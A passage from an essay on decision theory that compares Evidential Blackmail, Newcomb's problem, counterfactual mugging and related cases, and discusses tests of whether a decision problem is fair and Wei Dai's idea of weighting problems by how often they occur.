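Followers of EDT also face a trap, Evidential Blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein describe. A program that trades stocks assigns a 0.4% probability to a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can read the program's code finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the program would pay a demand for $100 million. The researcher sends the demand only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the program will pay.

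Once the demand arrives, paying is evidence that there is no scandal, so EDT recommends paying $100 million rather than losing $150 million to a scandal. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. A program that would pay receives the demand 99.6% of the time and loses about $100.2 million on average, including the rare scandals. A program that would refuse loses only $0.6 million on average.

These traps don't seem pathological. A theory that is supposed to guide action should keep people from paying for a box they can expect to be empty, or paying a blackmailer who can't help them. A weakness is still real when someone designs an offer to exploit it, just as a bad financial rule is still bad when a fraudster has studied it.

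A profit motive can't be the whole test, though. A wealthy opponent of some theory could pay people to run negated-policy problems against it, and those people would then have an ordinary motive too. Giving up money doesn't always show a mistake either. A UDT follower in counterfactual mugging hands over $100 they could have kept, because they judge the choice from before the coin landed. The stronger point against CDT is that on Monday the buyer already expects to lose money, when he knows the same things about the boxes as he will on Tuesday.

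### The cases side by side

The table below compares the four cases with Newcomb's problem and the negated-policy problem. To apply the test of replacement, we replace any theory the problem singles out with the chooser and check whether the same agents still do better. A problem that singles out no theory passes automatically.

| Problem | Same action, same payoff? | Survives replacing the named theory by the chooser? | Free of any gap in computing power? | Likely to be met? |
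|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | yes, if only the choice matters | yes | yes, a rough forecast is enough | not as described, but Parfit's hitchhiker is similar |
| Negated-policy problem | yes | no, everyone gets the smaller prize | no, if the rival must work out T's answer | hardly ever |
| Agent Simulates Predictor | no | yes | no | only loosely, in bargaining |
| Counterfactual mugging | only if the whole policy counts | yes | yes, a rough forecast is enough | hardly ever |
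| Ultimatum opponent who yields only to real rocks | no | no, two $9 rocks get nothing | yes | hard bargainers are common, rocks are not |
| Oesterheld and Conitzer's boxes | yes, on average | yes | yes, anything better than guessing will do | possibly, since someone profits |

Only the second test classes Newcomb's problem as fair and the negated-policy problem as unfair, as most people want, without relying on a view about rarity or computing power. It also classes Agent Simulates Predictor and counterfactual mugging as fair. Someone who finds either of those unfair needs a further reason, and the natural reasons conflict. A ban on gaps in computing power would exclude Agent Simulates Predictor but not counterfactual mugging. A rule that only actions may count would exclude counterfactual mugging but might also exclude Newcomb's problem.

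The last column is the least certain. One forum commenter thinks demands that no general method could satisfy are quite common, and gives toddlers as an example of who makes them.

### Weighing problems by how often they occur

Wei Dai would make the last column the main one. He thinks a problem is fair if it captures some aspect of a real problem, and he sees little use in defining a class of fair problems. If a theory could handle Agent Simulates Predictor without doing worse on other problems, excluding it would only hide a fault in the theories that fail it. He suggests looking for the decision theory that makes the best trade-offs across the problems we, or the AIs we build, can expect to face.

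This takes much of the force out of the negated-policy problem. Every theory would still fail one, but a failure would count for very little if nobody was likely to face it. Suppose someone proposes a rule that always does the opposite of what T recommends. Say it earns $1,000 more than T on problems rigged against T, and $1,000 less on ordinary problems. If a share *f* of all problems are rigged, the rule gains an average of

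$1,000 × *f* − $1,000 × (1 − *f*) = $1,000 × (2*f* − 1).

The rule is better than T only if more than half of all problems are rigged against T. If one in ten is, the rule loses an average of $800 per problem.

A less crude rule would reverse T only when a problem looked rigged. Suppose it correctly flags 90% of rigged problems and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones. It then gains $900 × *f* on the rigged problems and loses $10 × (1 − *f*) on the ordinary ones, so it is worth adopting if more than about 1.1% of problems are rigged. Wei Dai makes a similar but more general argument. If one theory does well on problems like Agent Simulates Predictor and another does well on the rest, we can combine them into a theory that classifies each problem and then applies whichever of the two does better on that kind.

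The forum writer he was replying to suspected that doing well on such problems means doing badly on others. The suspicion has some merit when the problem contains a predictor, because the predictor will respond to the combined theory rather than to whichever part of it takes over. For example, an agent that has to run the predictor to recognise Agent Simulates Predictor recognises it too late. Someone can also still build a negated-policy problem against the combined theory, although it would again have little weight.

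The weights themselves are harder to defend. Nobody has a list of the problems that agents will face, so the weights have to come from someone's beliefs about the future. A person who expects to deal with many good predictors will rank the theories differently from a person who expects none, even if they agree about what each theory earns in each problem. We would also have to weigh problems by what is at stake, so that one rigged problem worth $1,000,000 counts as much as a thousand ordinary ones worth $1,000.

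The weights can also depend on which theories people follow. Suppose it costs the seller of the two boxes one cent to approach each customer. She makes $0.25 from every buyer, so she profits if more than 4% of the people she approaches follow CDT. If enough of them give up CDT that the share falls below 4%, she stops selling, and CDT no longer costs its remaining followers anything. By Wei Dai's standard, CDT would then be a better theory only because other people had abandoned it.

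It is also unclear what such a ranking would tell us. As Oesterheld and Conitzer note, someone could believe that one-boxing is rational and still keep using CDT, because they expect never to meet Newcomb's predictor and so to lose almost nothing. That may be a sensible way to choose a working rule, but it leaves open whether CDT gives the right answer in Newcomb's problem. The forum writer who defended fair classes made the related point that asking what does best on one class of problems leads to CDT, while asking about a wider class leads to TDT, and that people learned something from both questions whether or not the problems ever occur.

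For some problems, there may be no evidence from which to set the weights. Whether to pay in counterfactual mugging depends on whether No-mega is more or less than about half as likely as Omega to turn up, and nobody has met either. One commenter on Nesov's post declined to commit to a policy for that reason, but allowed that fallible human versions of both might exist.
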